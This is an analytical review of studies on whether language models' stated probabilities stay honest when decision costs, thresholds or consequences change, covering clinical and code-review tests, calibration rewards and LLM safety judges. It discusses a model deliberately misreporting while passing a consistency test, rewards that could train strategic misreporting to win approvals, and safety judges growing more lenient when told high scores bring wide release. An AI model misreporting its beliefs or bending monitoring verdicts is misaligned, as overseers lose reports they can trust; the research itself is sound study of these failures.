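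Their test works without knowing how the model weighs different errors. A rational agent's choice depends on the patient only through the probability that the patient is ill. The agent may act somewhat randomly or dislike missed diagnoses more than false alarms, but among patients with the same stated probability, its choice should give no further clue about who is ill. With a for the action, θ for the patient's true condition and p for the stated probability, this means that

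P(a | p, θ) = P(a | p).

Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of an illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have it, and diagnoses it in 50 of the 100. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has, about 15 of those 50 should be ill. If 25 are, the model must have used information that the stated probability left out.

As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should also shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that probabilities and actions alone cannot test anything beyond these two conditions without assumptions about how bad each outcome is. If both conditions hold, some near-rational agent who sincerely held the stated probabilities would behave the same way. This does not prove that the model itself holds them, and a sufficiently capable model could pass the test while deliberately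 misreporting.

All 16 combinations of model and task violated the independence condition. To see how much this matters, the researchers predicted the patients' true conditions from the stated probabilities, then added the model's action as a second predictor and measured how much the squared error fell. If the stated probability already included all the model's information about a patient's condition, adding the action would not reduce the error.

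| Model | Average reduction in prediction error (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3% to 8.5%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2% to 13.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8% to 15.1%) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1% to 24.3%) |

For most of the models, then, the probability left out little of what their actions revealed. The average reduction also differed by task and was 16.3% for heart disease but only 2.1% for fever. The condition about rising probabilities held more often. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly satisfied it, six were consistent with a weaker version, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

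These results show that a stated probability can be an incomplete guide to a model's decisions even when nobody mentions stakes, but they don't come from changing the costs. One comparison in the same study comes closer to changing the policy. In some prompts, Yamin and colleagues said they would score the probability by its squared error. That rule rewards honest reports, so the announcement gives the model no reason to change its answer. For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, the answers differed from the standard ones by no more than repeated calls would explain. Llama's answers differed by about 22 points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large differences, compared with the roughly 14 points that repeated calls would explain.

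In a companion paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told the same models what penalties to apply to errors in the same four tasks, and found that all the models had trouble acting on them. To estimate the penalties a model was really applying, they combined its decisions under the stated penalties with probabilities it had given without them, which assumes that the probabilities did not change. Suppose a user tells a model to treat a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The model gives a patient a 20% chance of being ill when no penalties are stated, but lowers its estimate to 8% when they are, so it rules the illness out. An analyst who still assumes 20% will conclude that the model counts a missed illness as less than four times as bad as a false alarm, although it applied the 10:1 ratio correctly to the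 lower probability. Changes in the models' probabilities could therefore explain some of their apparent trouble with penalties.

### Why RiskEval looks stable

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Event the model judges | What changes | Threshold in the prompt | Movement in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kudum and colleagues, code review | Someone else's patch fails | Equal costs to 10:1 | Yes | In single cases, and on average for three of four reviewers |
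| Wang and colleagues, RiskEval | The model's own answer is right | Penalty of up to 100 | No | Almost none on average |
| Yamin and colleagues, 20 datasets | An outside event occurs | No payoffs to payoffs | No | Large in single cases |
| Yamin and colleagues, clinical tasks | A patient has a condition | Announcement of a scoring rule | No | Clear for Llama only |

RiskEval and the 20-dataset benchmark may not conflict. Every RiskEval prompt contains a scoring rule, so the experiment would miss a shift that happens when payoffs are introduced and stays the same as they grow. The benchmark is designed to detect that kind of shift. But this can't reconcile RiskEval with the code-review results, where the probabilities moved even though both prompts contained costs.

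Averages could hide some of the movement in RiskEval. The following four reports are invented:

| Question | Confidence, low penalty | Confidence, high penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .60 | .75 | +.15 |
| B | .70 | .85 | +.15 |
| C | .80 | .65 | −.15 |
| D | .90 | .75 | −.15 |
| Average | .75 | .75 | 0 |

Every report moves by 15 points, but the average stays at 75%. The movement also changes decisions. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is .80, so someone using the low-penalty reports would answer C and D, while someone using the high-penalty reports would answer only B. The Brier score may barely change either. If the model is right about A and D and wrong about B and C, its score goes from .325 to .318. Wang and colleagues found that the Brier score and their other calibration measures were also stable, but that does not rule out this pattern.

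Grok's estimates in code review followed this pattern, but the other three reviewers' averages fell by 7 to 10 points, and RiskEval would have detected shifts of that size. Averaging can therefore explain only part of the difference. Wang and colleagues saved the models' responses to each question, so they could check how much each reported confidence changed. They would have to exclude questions where the model changed its answer, because its confidence would then refer to a different event.

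The RiskEval models' confidence may also have stayed stable because they barely registered the penalty. Their almost constant rate of abstention fits this explanation. By contrast, the code reviewers' decisions under the 10:1 policy were far from constant, and most of them followed from the changed probabilities. But a model could also register the penalty, keep its confidence unchanged and still answer by default, which would produce the same RiskEval results.

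Reported probabilities can change without a threshold stated in the prompt, at least when payoffs first appear. None of the prompts in the 20-dataset benchmark stated a threshold, and the estimates still changed a lot. The code-review data can't separate the threshold's effect from that of the costs.

Model size does not separate the stable results from the unstable ones. RiskEval included a small model, Gemma-3n-E4B, and its average confidence changed as little as the other models' did. GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, showed one of the clearest shifts in code review. Size may still affect how far the estimates move, since the largest Gemma and Qwen models were fairly stable when they reasoned step by step. Comparing models across these experiments can't show whether it does, because the models also differ in their training and in the questions they answered.

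The remaining difference is whether the model judges its own answer or an outside case. A model that has just worked out an answer may base its confidence on how the work went, which has no obvious connection to the penalty. A model reviewing someone else's patch hasn't done that work and may be more easily swayed by other numbers in the prompt. This is plausible, but none of these experiments put the same questions to the same model in both forms. Researchers could do so by showing a model its own earlier answer as if another student had written it, then asking for the probability that it is correct, once with a low penalty and once with a high one.

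## How the decision policy could enter the number

The code-review experiment shows that reported probabilities can change with the decision policy, but not how this happens. A model might copy a number from the prompt or shift its estimate towards one. It might choose an action first and then state a probability that fits, or treat the costs as evidence about the case. Training might also have taught it to report whatever number leads to a rewarded decision. The remedy depends on the explanation. Deleting the threshold from the prompt would stop a model from copying it, but wouldn't help if the model is reacting to the costs.

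### Copying and anchoring

Mistral sometimes copied the threshold. When the monitor's card read CLEAR, it reported the exact 10:1 threshold, 0.090909090909, in 37 of 80 cases, and in none of the 80 matching equal-cost prompts. When Kudum and colleagues raised the penalty to 20:1 and printed the new threshold, exact reports of it rose from 1 to 18 out of 40. A reviewer weighing the evidence about each patch would be unlikely to arrive at the same twelve decimal places in dozens of cases.

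The other reviewers rarely copied the threshold. DeepSeek gave the exact 10:1 threshold once in 80 cases and the 20:1 threshold four times in 40, and Grok and GPT/Codex never gave either. Copying also can't explain Mistral's large losses under the 10:1 policy. Whenever Mistral copied a threshold, it rejected the patch, as the rule requires when the probability equals the threshold. The large losses came from failing patches to which it gave probabilities below the threshold.

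A copied threshold can still cause problems in software because the printed number is slightly smaller than 1/11. A program that calculated 1/11 itself would treat the report as just below the threshold and approve the patch. When Kudum and colleagues compared the reports with a binary approximation instead of the printed decimal, 66 of Mistral's decisions changed.

Anchoring is a weaker form of the same influence, in which a number pulls an estimate towards itself without replacing it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. If code reviewers anchor on the threshold, lowering it from .50 to .091 should lower most of their estimates. The average estimate fell for three of the four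 reviewers.

Models that grade text respond to numbers from earlier evaluations. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the other, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. They made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting. The table compares the two conditions.

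| Model | Change in score (95% interval) | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −.706 (−1.139 to −.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −.411 (−.457 to −.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −.269 (−.326 to −.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −.254 (−.298 to −.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −.233 (−.324 to −.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −.072 (−.130 to −.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −.025 (−.050 to −.001) | +0.1 |
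| Llama-3.1-8B | −.009 (−.054 to +.038) | +4.2 |

The effect was weakest for code review, at −.047 on average, and close to −.3 for the other three kinds of text.

It's less clear that the number itself was responsible. A judge that anchors should give a lower score after seeing a 1.0 than after seeing a 3.9. When GPT-4.1 graded a summary, each extra point in the previous score raised the new score by about .27. On a piece of creative writing, the model's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the earlier score appeared, but whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 may have reacted to learning that someone had already failed the text, which would be reasonable, since nobody had told it that the scores were random. A decision threshold differs from an earlier score because it doesn't include a judgment of the case.

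Telling the model to ignore the earlier score didn't reliably help. On the summary, the warning removed the link between the old score and the new one, but the overall drop was still .457, compared with .429 without the warning. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 judged whether marketing messages followed a company's rules. Showing the model a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning and by an estimated zero with it.

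Earlier work on language-model judges focused on other influences. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve biases, including a preference for longer answers and deference to a stated majority opinion, but none concerns the consequences of an error.

Anchoring also doesn't easily explain why reviewers approved so many bad patches under the 10:1 policy. Anchoring on .091 can lower a high estimate to .091 but not below it, and the rule approves only patches with estimates below .091. Yet GPT/Codex placed many more failing patches below .091 under the 10:1 policy than under equal costs. Anchoring could produce this result if the equal-cost threshold of .50 had raised low estimates. For example, GPT/Codex might report 5% for a patch when the prompt contains no threshold, 20% when it contains .50, and 6% when it contains .091. The risk-only prompts can test this explanation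 because they contain no threshold. If this explanation is right, many of the estimates from those prompts should be below .091.

### Choosing the action first

A reviewer might also first decide whether to approve the patch and then choose a probability to match. Suppose it is inclined to approve and reports a 30% risk under equal costs, where any risk below 50% permits approval. If it is still inclined to approve under the 10:1 policy, it has to report a risk below 9.1% to be consistent with that decision. The reported risk then falls because the threshold for approval is lower.

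This would explain why estimates fell and more failing patches ended up below the threshold. Unlike anchoring, it also predicts that estimates will fall sharply for patches the reviewer approves under both policies and hardly change for those it rejects under both, since a 60% risk justifies rejection either way. Kudum and colleagues have the matched responses needed to check this but don't report the changes separately for the two groups.

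A reviewer that chose its probabilities to justify its actions should rarely state a probability that contradicts its action. GPT/Codex and Grok fit this explanation, because they almost always chose the action that their stated probability implied. But a reviewer that estimated the risk first and then followed the rule would be just as consistent. DeepSeek fits less well, because its action contradicted its stated probability in about a quarter of cases.

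The response format put the probability before the action. A language model writes its output in sequence, so the written action can't have affected the number. But the model could already have chosen an action in its reasoning, or in the internal computation that produces the number. Kudum and colleagues also collected 48 responses per reviewer with the action first, but report no results for them.

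Text that a model has already written can strongly affect the probabilities it reports. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case several times without asking for a number. They then asked repeatedly for a probability, starting from each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case. If the reasoning had included a decision to approve, the probability might well have shifted to fit that decision. This is an inference, because the prompts asked the models to reason about the case, not about an action.

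The main experiment in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that capable models shape their probabilities to suit particular actions. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each case, covering kidney disease, a social deduction game called Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for probabilities. Others asked for decisions given a threshold, penalties for two kinds of error, or the terms of a bet. They tested how well a single underlying degree of belief could predict all the answers. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power available from all the other answers combined. These models' decisions therefore largely followed an estimate that they could give without seeing any penalties. However, each probability came from its own prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have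 reported the same number alongside a decision that carried penalties for error.

### Reading the costs as evidence

A heavy penalty can rationally change a reviewer's estimate that a patch will fail, because it could suggest that bad cases are common. Suppose a reviewer thinks an organisation is equally likely to be in a good period, when 10% of patches fail, or a bad one, when 50% do. Its assumed base rate is then 30%. Suppose it also believes that organisations impose a 10:1 penalty in 60% of bad periods but only 20% of good ones. After seeing the penalty, it should put the chance of a bad period at .6/(.6 + .2), or 75%, which raises the base rate to 40%. If it had given a patch a 20% chance of failing, it should now raise that to 28%.

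On this account, a heavier penalty for approving bad patches should raise the estimated risk, but the average estimate fell for three of the four code reviewers. The reviewers were also given the failure rate, which should have left them little to infer from the penalty. Even if they did not fully rely on that rate, this would not explain a fall. Wang and colleagues also found little sign of such an inference in RiskEval, where a penalty of 100 could have suggested that the questions were unusually hard.

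A reader could draw the opposite conclusion from a heavy penalty, because an organisation that takes bad patches so seriously may already have screened out most of them. That inference would lower the estimates, as happened in the experiment. Since a heavy penalty could raise or lower the estimates, the direction of the change can't rule out the explanation that the model uses the costs as evidence. A better test is to tell the model that someone chose the costs by rolling dice. A model that had been using them as evidence should then stop, while the estimates of a model that anchors on numbers would probably still shift with them.

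### What training rewards

A model may have learned copying and action-first reporting in training. Whether a reward encourages honest probabilities depends on how it scores a report that is wrong but leads to the right decision. Suppose a model believes that a patch has a 20% chance of failing. The table gives the expected Brier score for several probabilities it could report, and the expected loss if software applies the 10:1 rule to them. Lower is better in both columns.

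| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected loss under the 10:1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | .1825 | 2.00 |
| .10 | .1700 | .80 |
| .20 | .1600 | .80 |
| .90 | .6500 | .80 |

The Brier score is best at .20, the model's actual belief, because under a proper scoring rule an honest report always has the best expected score. The decision loss is the same for every report at or above .091. Training on that loss alone would teach the model which side of the threshold to report, but not to report .20 rather than .90.

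Even a proper scoring rule can fail to elicit a person's real belief if they have something else at stake. Kadane and Winkler analysed this problem in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988). Suppose a person will have $50,000 if a project fails and $100,000 if it succeeds, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them if it fails. They believe the chance of failure is 20%, and they receive a small payment based on the Brier score of the probability they report. Overstating the risk works like insurance, because it pays them more if the project fails, when they need the money most. Their best report is therefore about 33%, which doubles the odds of failure from 1:4 to 1:2.

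This distortion disappears if the reporter maximises expected reward, as standard reinforcement learning trains a model to do. But a stake in the decision can distort the report even then. Suppose a model's penalty is its Brier score, and it also earns a bonus of .05 whenever the software approves a patch, perhaps because users dislike rejections. For a patch with a 20% risk, the honest report leads to approval if both errors count equally, so the model gains nothing by misreporting. Under the 10:1 rule, the honest report leads to rejection and an expected penalty of .160. Reporting 9% raises the expected Brier score to .172 but earns the bonus, for a net penalty of .122. The model would learn to report 20% under the first policy and 9% under the second. The code-review experiment doesn't show that the reviewers had such a reward, but a mild preference for approval would be enough to produce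 the pattern.

### Training models to state their confidence

Reinforcement learning for language models often gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) considers a model that chooses among fixed options and explains why this reward trains its answers but not its probabilities. If option A is right 70% of the time and the model picks it 70% of the time, its expected reward is .7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58. Always picking A earns .70, so the reward pushes the model towards putting all its probability on A.

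Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the point for a correct answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and it also favours the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns .36 on average. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, the honest answer would earn about −.07 on average, and the model would do better by giving the deliberately wrong one.

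The method improved calibration. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was .37 after ordinary training and .03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other question sets, the gap was .40 before training, .46 after ordinary training and .21 with the new reward.

Not every reward for confidence has this property. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recent ones that are not proper scoring rules. One penalises the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. The simplest version, without the smoothing, illustrates how such a penalty can favour an inaccurate report. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, stating a confidence of q has an expected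 penalty of .2(1 − q) + .8q = .2 + .6q, which is lowest when q is zero.

These rewards concern the model's confidence in its own answers, and none includes a decision policy that changes from case to case. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the policy in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Following a proposal by Kalai and colleagues, they told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold t, which they drew at random for each training question. The scoring worked as in RiskEval, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model did not learn to use the threshold. It refused about as often whatever t was, and refused too much even at t = 0, when a wrong answer carried no penalty. This version didn't ask for a probability, so it can't show whether a stated confidence would have changed with the threshold.

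Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt and asked the model for a confidence alongside its answer. Software compared the confidence with a threshold afterwards, and the reward averaged the results over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. With every threshold weighted equally, this is exactly the reward Damani and colleagues use. The averaging encourages the model to report what it believes, because any other report leads to the wrong decision at some threshold. If a model believes its answer has a 20% chance of being correct but reports 10%, the decision is right at a threshold of 5% or 50% but wrong at 15%.

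In the training study most relevant to policy dependence, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the six small models on decision problems from the 20-dataset benchmark. The training target was always the model's reference belief and the action it implied. In the version without written reasoning, movement beyond noise fell from .16–.24 to .02–.12. The improvement carried over well to new ways of presenting the payoffs, where movement rose by at most .02. On new subjects, movement was two to three times as large as on familiar ones.

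This shows that training can weaken the link between payoffs and probabilities, but not that earlier training created that link. The training targets were also the models' own first estimates rather than real outcomes, so the models learned to repeat those estimates whether or not they were accurate.

### Explanations that the code-review data cannot separate

When Mistral reports 0.090909090909 and rejects the patch, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have copied the threshold instead of estimating a probability. It may have started from the threshold and had no strong reason to change it. Or it may have chosen to reject the patch first, then reported the lowest probability that allowed this. Kudum and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between copying, anchoring and action-first reporting.

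The explanation may differ between reviewers. Copying the threshold clearly explains some of the fall in Mistral's estimates, but GPT/Codex never reported the exact threshold and its estimates fell further on average. The reviewers also wrote a short rationale with each response, which Kudum and colleagues did not analyse. These rationales might show whether a reviewer mentions the penalty or the threshold when justifying its number. This would be weak evidence, because a model's explanation of an estimate need not describe how the model produced it.

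## Safety judging: rubrics, consequences and verdicts

A safety judge is a language model that reads a chatbot's reply, or a record of an AI agent's actions, and rules it safe or unsafe, usually by applying a written rubric. Safety judging has no fixed standard like the tests that decided whether a patch had failed in the code-review experiment. A stricter rubric should raise the probability that a borderline reply is unsafe, but a heavier penalty for missing unsafe replies should not. The two changes are easy to confuse because both lead a company to block more replies.

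Suppose a chatbot's reply explains that bleach and ammonia-based cleaners give off a toxic vapour when mixed, but doesn't warn the reader to keep them apart. The event to predict is that trained reviewers applying the rubric would call the reply unsafe.

| | What counts as unsafe | Penalties | Probability | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Instructions for producing a toxic substance | 1:1 | 20% | 50% | Show |
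| Stricter rubric | Any dangerous reaction described without a warning | 1:1 | 90% | 50% | Block |
| Heavier penalty for missing an unsafe reply | Instructions for producing a toxic substance | 10:1 | 20% | 9.1% | Block |

The company blocks the reply after either change. With the stricter rubric, the reply now probably breaks the rules. With the heavier penalty, the reply is still probably acceptable, but its 20% risk is now above the threshold. A log of verdicts alone would look the same in both cases.

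### Severity is not probability

Some moderation systems report how severe content is, which is different from the probability that it is unsafe. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to score content from 0 to 100, divided into five 20-point tiers from benign to extreme. A strict platform treats scores of 20 or more as unsafe, a moderate one starts at 40, and a loose one at 60. These cutoffs belong to the rubric because they determine which content counts as unsafe, even though they look like decision thresholds.

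A severity score of 50 means that the content is moderately severe, not that it has a 50% chance of being unsafe. Suppose a judge assigns a 30% probability to reviewers placing a reply in the benign tier, 40% to low, 20% to moderate and 10% to high. The probability that the reply is unsafe is then 70% on the strict platform, 30% on the moderate one and 10% on the loose one. Each platform should compare its probability with a threshold set by its penalties for errors. If missing an unsafe reply is penalized ten times as heavily as blocking a safe one, the threshold is about 9%, so all three should block the reply.

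Ding and colleagues tested existing moderation models on 4,000 examples that people had sorted into the five tiers. They calculated each model's probability of answering "unsafe" and chose a separate cutoff for each level of strictness. The models still did much better at some levels than at others. For Qwen3Guard, the F1 score on user prompts dropped by 19.2% between its best and worst levels. (F1 combines the share of unsafe content a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.)

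Some of that drop may come from the mix of examples. Half the examples count as unsafe under the strict standard but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall when unsafe content is rarer. A model that catches 90% of unsafe content and wrongly flags 10% of safe content would have an F1 of .90 on the strict mix and about .82 on the loose one.

A more basic reason a new cutoff can't replace a new definition is that the definition can change which of two messages is more likely to break the rubric. A mild insult might have a 95% chance of breaking a strict rubric, and an ambiguous question about explosives a 60% chance. Under a loose rubric, those chances might fall to 2% and 50%. No cutoff on the strict probabilities would flag the question and let the insult through, so the model has to estimate the probabilities again under the new rubric.

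### Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether judges respond to what a rubric means or to how it is worded. Their judges read records of AI agents at work and applied a rubric with six rules, such as a ban on sharing user data without authorisation. Each judge returned a verdict and a short rationale, but no probability. The researchers proposed three principles:

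- If a new version of the rubric means the same as the old one, verdicts should not change.
- If the rubric becomes more lenient, verdicts should change from unsafe to safe, and hardly ever the other way.
- Any remaining instability should be concentrated in ambiguous cases, which they define as those where human labels differ between a strict and a lenient standard.

A judge that ignored the rubric entirely would satisfy the first principle, but it would fail the second.

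Three kinds of rewrite tested the first principle. One changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Another substituted synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions to the front, so a ban on sharing private information without authorisation began by saying that sharing it is acceptable with authorisation.

A language model wrote the new versions, and three people compared each one with the original. They checked the force of the obligations, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict in case of doubt, and how serious a risk has to be to count. The last two are closer to decision rules than to definitions, so the check covered both rules and definitions. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that none of the six points had changed. About 97% passed at the first attempt,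 and the researchers replaced the rest with versions that passed.

Verdicts can also change when the prompt stays the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a judge compare pairs of chatbot answers, and 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed when the judge received the same prompts again. That rate may not apply to safety verdicts, so Weng and colleagues measured the rate themselves. They ran each original prompt three times at temperature zero and counted how often two runs disagreed. They then subtracted this rate from the share of verdicts that flipped after a rewrite, and the last four columns of the table show the difference.

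| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

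Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini all changed more verdicts than noise would explain. GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like one of the least stable judges without the correction for noise, but most of its flips also happen when the rubric stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large flagship model in the group, changed no more verdicts than noise would explain.

The correction may be slightly too strong. Weng and colleagues use the majority verdict from the three original runs as their reference, which varies less than a single run. If a judge labels a record unsafe 80% of the time, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 26% of the time. If the researchers counted flips from the majority verdict, a harmless rewrite would produce a negative excess on such records. This could explain some of the negative figures in the table, including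 Sol's.

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. In one record, an agent republished health information from a website. Human labellers labelled this safe under both standards, and so did DeepSeek in all three runs with the original rubric. With the exceptions at the front, DeepSeek labelled it unsafe because the agent had not checked that it was authorised to use the copyrighted text. Putting authorisation first may have made it look like the main question.

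A flip can improve a verdict. In another record, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge labelled this unsafe every time under the original rubric. When the rubric's exceptions were moved, the verdict changed to safe. Weng and colleagues count this as a failure because the rubric's meaning was the same, but the new verdict seems to be right.

The size of the effect depends on the rubric as well as the judge. With a second rubric, GPT-5.4-mini had the largest excess of the four smaller judges, at 6.1%, and Claude Haiku had the smallest, at 0.5%. When Weng and colleagues later collected new data with the first rubric, moving the exceptions still produced an excess of 9.5% for DeepSeek, but Gemini's overall excess had fallen from 7.6% to 3.2%. They note that companies may have updated the models between the two collections.

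### From a strict rubric to a lenient one

For the second principle, each judge read 200 records twice, once with a strict rubric and once with a lenient one. The verdict changed for 32.0% of the records with Claude Haiku, 35.0% with Gemini, 59.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.5% with GPT-5.4-mini and 70.5% with DeepSeek. Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from unsafe to safe.

For every judge that Weng and colleagues tested, the lenient rubric changed at least three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive rewrite that kept the same meaning. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real changes and to rewording with "comparable strength".

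The strict and lenient rubrics differ in two ways. The strict rubric counts any sharing of user data as unsafe unless the user has explicitly approved that recipient, whereas the lenient one requires either clear evidence that the user had not approved it or significant harm. When in doubt, the judge is supposed to choose "unsafe" under the strict rubric and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. The lenient rubric's narrower definition should lower the probability that a record is unsafe, but its default changes the decision threshold, so the changed verdicts can't show how much each difference contributed.

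The direction of the flips is also an easy test to pass. A judge that called every record unsafe under the strict rubric and safe under the lenient one would get a perfect result. There is some evidence that the judges overreacted. The four smaller judges changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on clear cases, where the human labels were the same under both standards, and 34% to 78% on ambiguous cases. The human labellers followed the benchmark's own standards, not these two rubrics, so some of the flips on clear cases may be correct. But if the standards are at all similar, the judges should have changed far fewer verdicts on the clear cases.

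### Flips on clear cases

For the third principle, Weng and colleagues call a flip "unreasonable" if it happens on a clear case after an equivalent rewrite. Such flips make up 18% of all flips for GPT-5.4-mini, 29% for Gemini, 31% for Claude Haiku and 43% for DeepSeek. The share is also 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although rewording the rubric caused no excess flips in its verdicts.

This is possible because the share is not corrected for noise, so it includes flips that would have happened with an unchanged rubric. In the samples for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, 100 of the 150 records with an ambiguity label were clear, and Sol was tested in the same configuration. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent, while the other two deliberately changed the rubric's emphasis. If rewording had no effect and random flips were equally likely across records and rewrites, about 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%, of the flips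 would still count as "unreasonable". Sol's 31% is below that figure and DeepSeek's 43% is close to it.

Weng and colleagues combine their three measures into a score from 0 to 1, and Sol receives .54, which they label "Fragile". Sol loses no points for rewording or for the direction of its flips, so the entire deduction comes from the uncorrected share of 31%. The grade is therefore not good evidence that Sol's verdicts depend on the wording of the rubric.

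A separate analysis in the same paper does correct for noise on clear cases. It gives an excess of 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically distinguishable from zero, so ambiguity can't explain all of the effect in the smaller judges. Weng and colleagues don't report this figure for Sol.

### Telling a judge what its verdicts will lead to

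*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) kept the replies the same and varied what the judges were told about the consequences of their verdicts. The 1,520 replies were of four kinds: safe answers, subtly harmful or misleading answers, refusals, and openly harmful answers. (The reply about bleach above resembles one of the subtly harmful answers.) The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each judged every reply under four conditions, for a planned total of 18,240 judgements.

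In the baseline condition, the judge's standing instructions described it only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three versions each added one of these consequences:

- Models with consistently low scores would undergo retraining.
- Models with consistently low safety scores would be permanently out of service.
- Models with consistently high safety scores would go out to millions of users.

Gupta and colleagues say they add a single sentence to the prompt. The full prompts also contain a label marking the information as important and a statement of purpose, for example that the evaluation is "a critical safety audit". Any of the three could affect a verdict.

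None of the versions states how serious an error would be, but a judge could infer it. If low scores end a model's use, wrongly calling a good reply unsafe becomes more serious, and the judge might reasonably require more certainty before doing so. If high scores lead to a wide release, missing an unsafe reply becomes more serious, so the judge should be stricter, even though the reply is equally safe in both cases.

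In the headline result, DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe in the baseline condition, but only 23.3% after reading that high scores would lead to a wide release. It became more lenient, although the harm it could infer from a wide release would justify being stricter. On subtly harmful answers to another set of requests, WildGuard, the same added text made DeepSeek-R1 slightly stricter, raising the share rated unsafe from 34.9% to 37.2%.

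The 9.8-point drop is the largest on these two safety benchmarks. The study also included MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, where DeepSeek-V3's rate for flawed answers fell by 12.5 points, from 73.8% to 61.3%. DeepSeek-R1 had a larger drop there, but it was measured on only about ten answers.

Gupta and colleagues say that the share of unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety benchmarks, which would be very unlikely if rises and falls were equally common. Their detailed results show 46 falls, 10 ties and 16 rises. The count should therefore be 56, and the 10 ties in it aren't evidence that a judge became more lenient.

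The test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, but the three added texts share one baseline for each judge and group of replies. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in the baseline run, it would look lenient in all three comparisons. Averaging over the three texts leaves 24 comparisons, with 17 falls, 5 rises and 2 ties. If these comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least 17 falls among the 22 that weren't ties about 0.8% of the time. They aren't fully independent either, because the three judges read the same replies. The results still suggest a tendency towards leniency, but with less certainty than the original test implies.

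The average effect is small. Gupta and colleagues report average drops that range from 2.2 to 3.5 points across combinations of judge and added text. Averaging their detailed results over both benchmarks instead gives drops of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Several of the published averages match the results for HarmBench alone.

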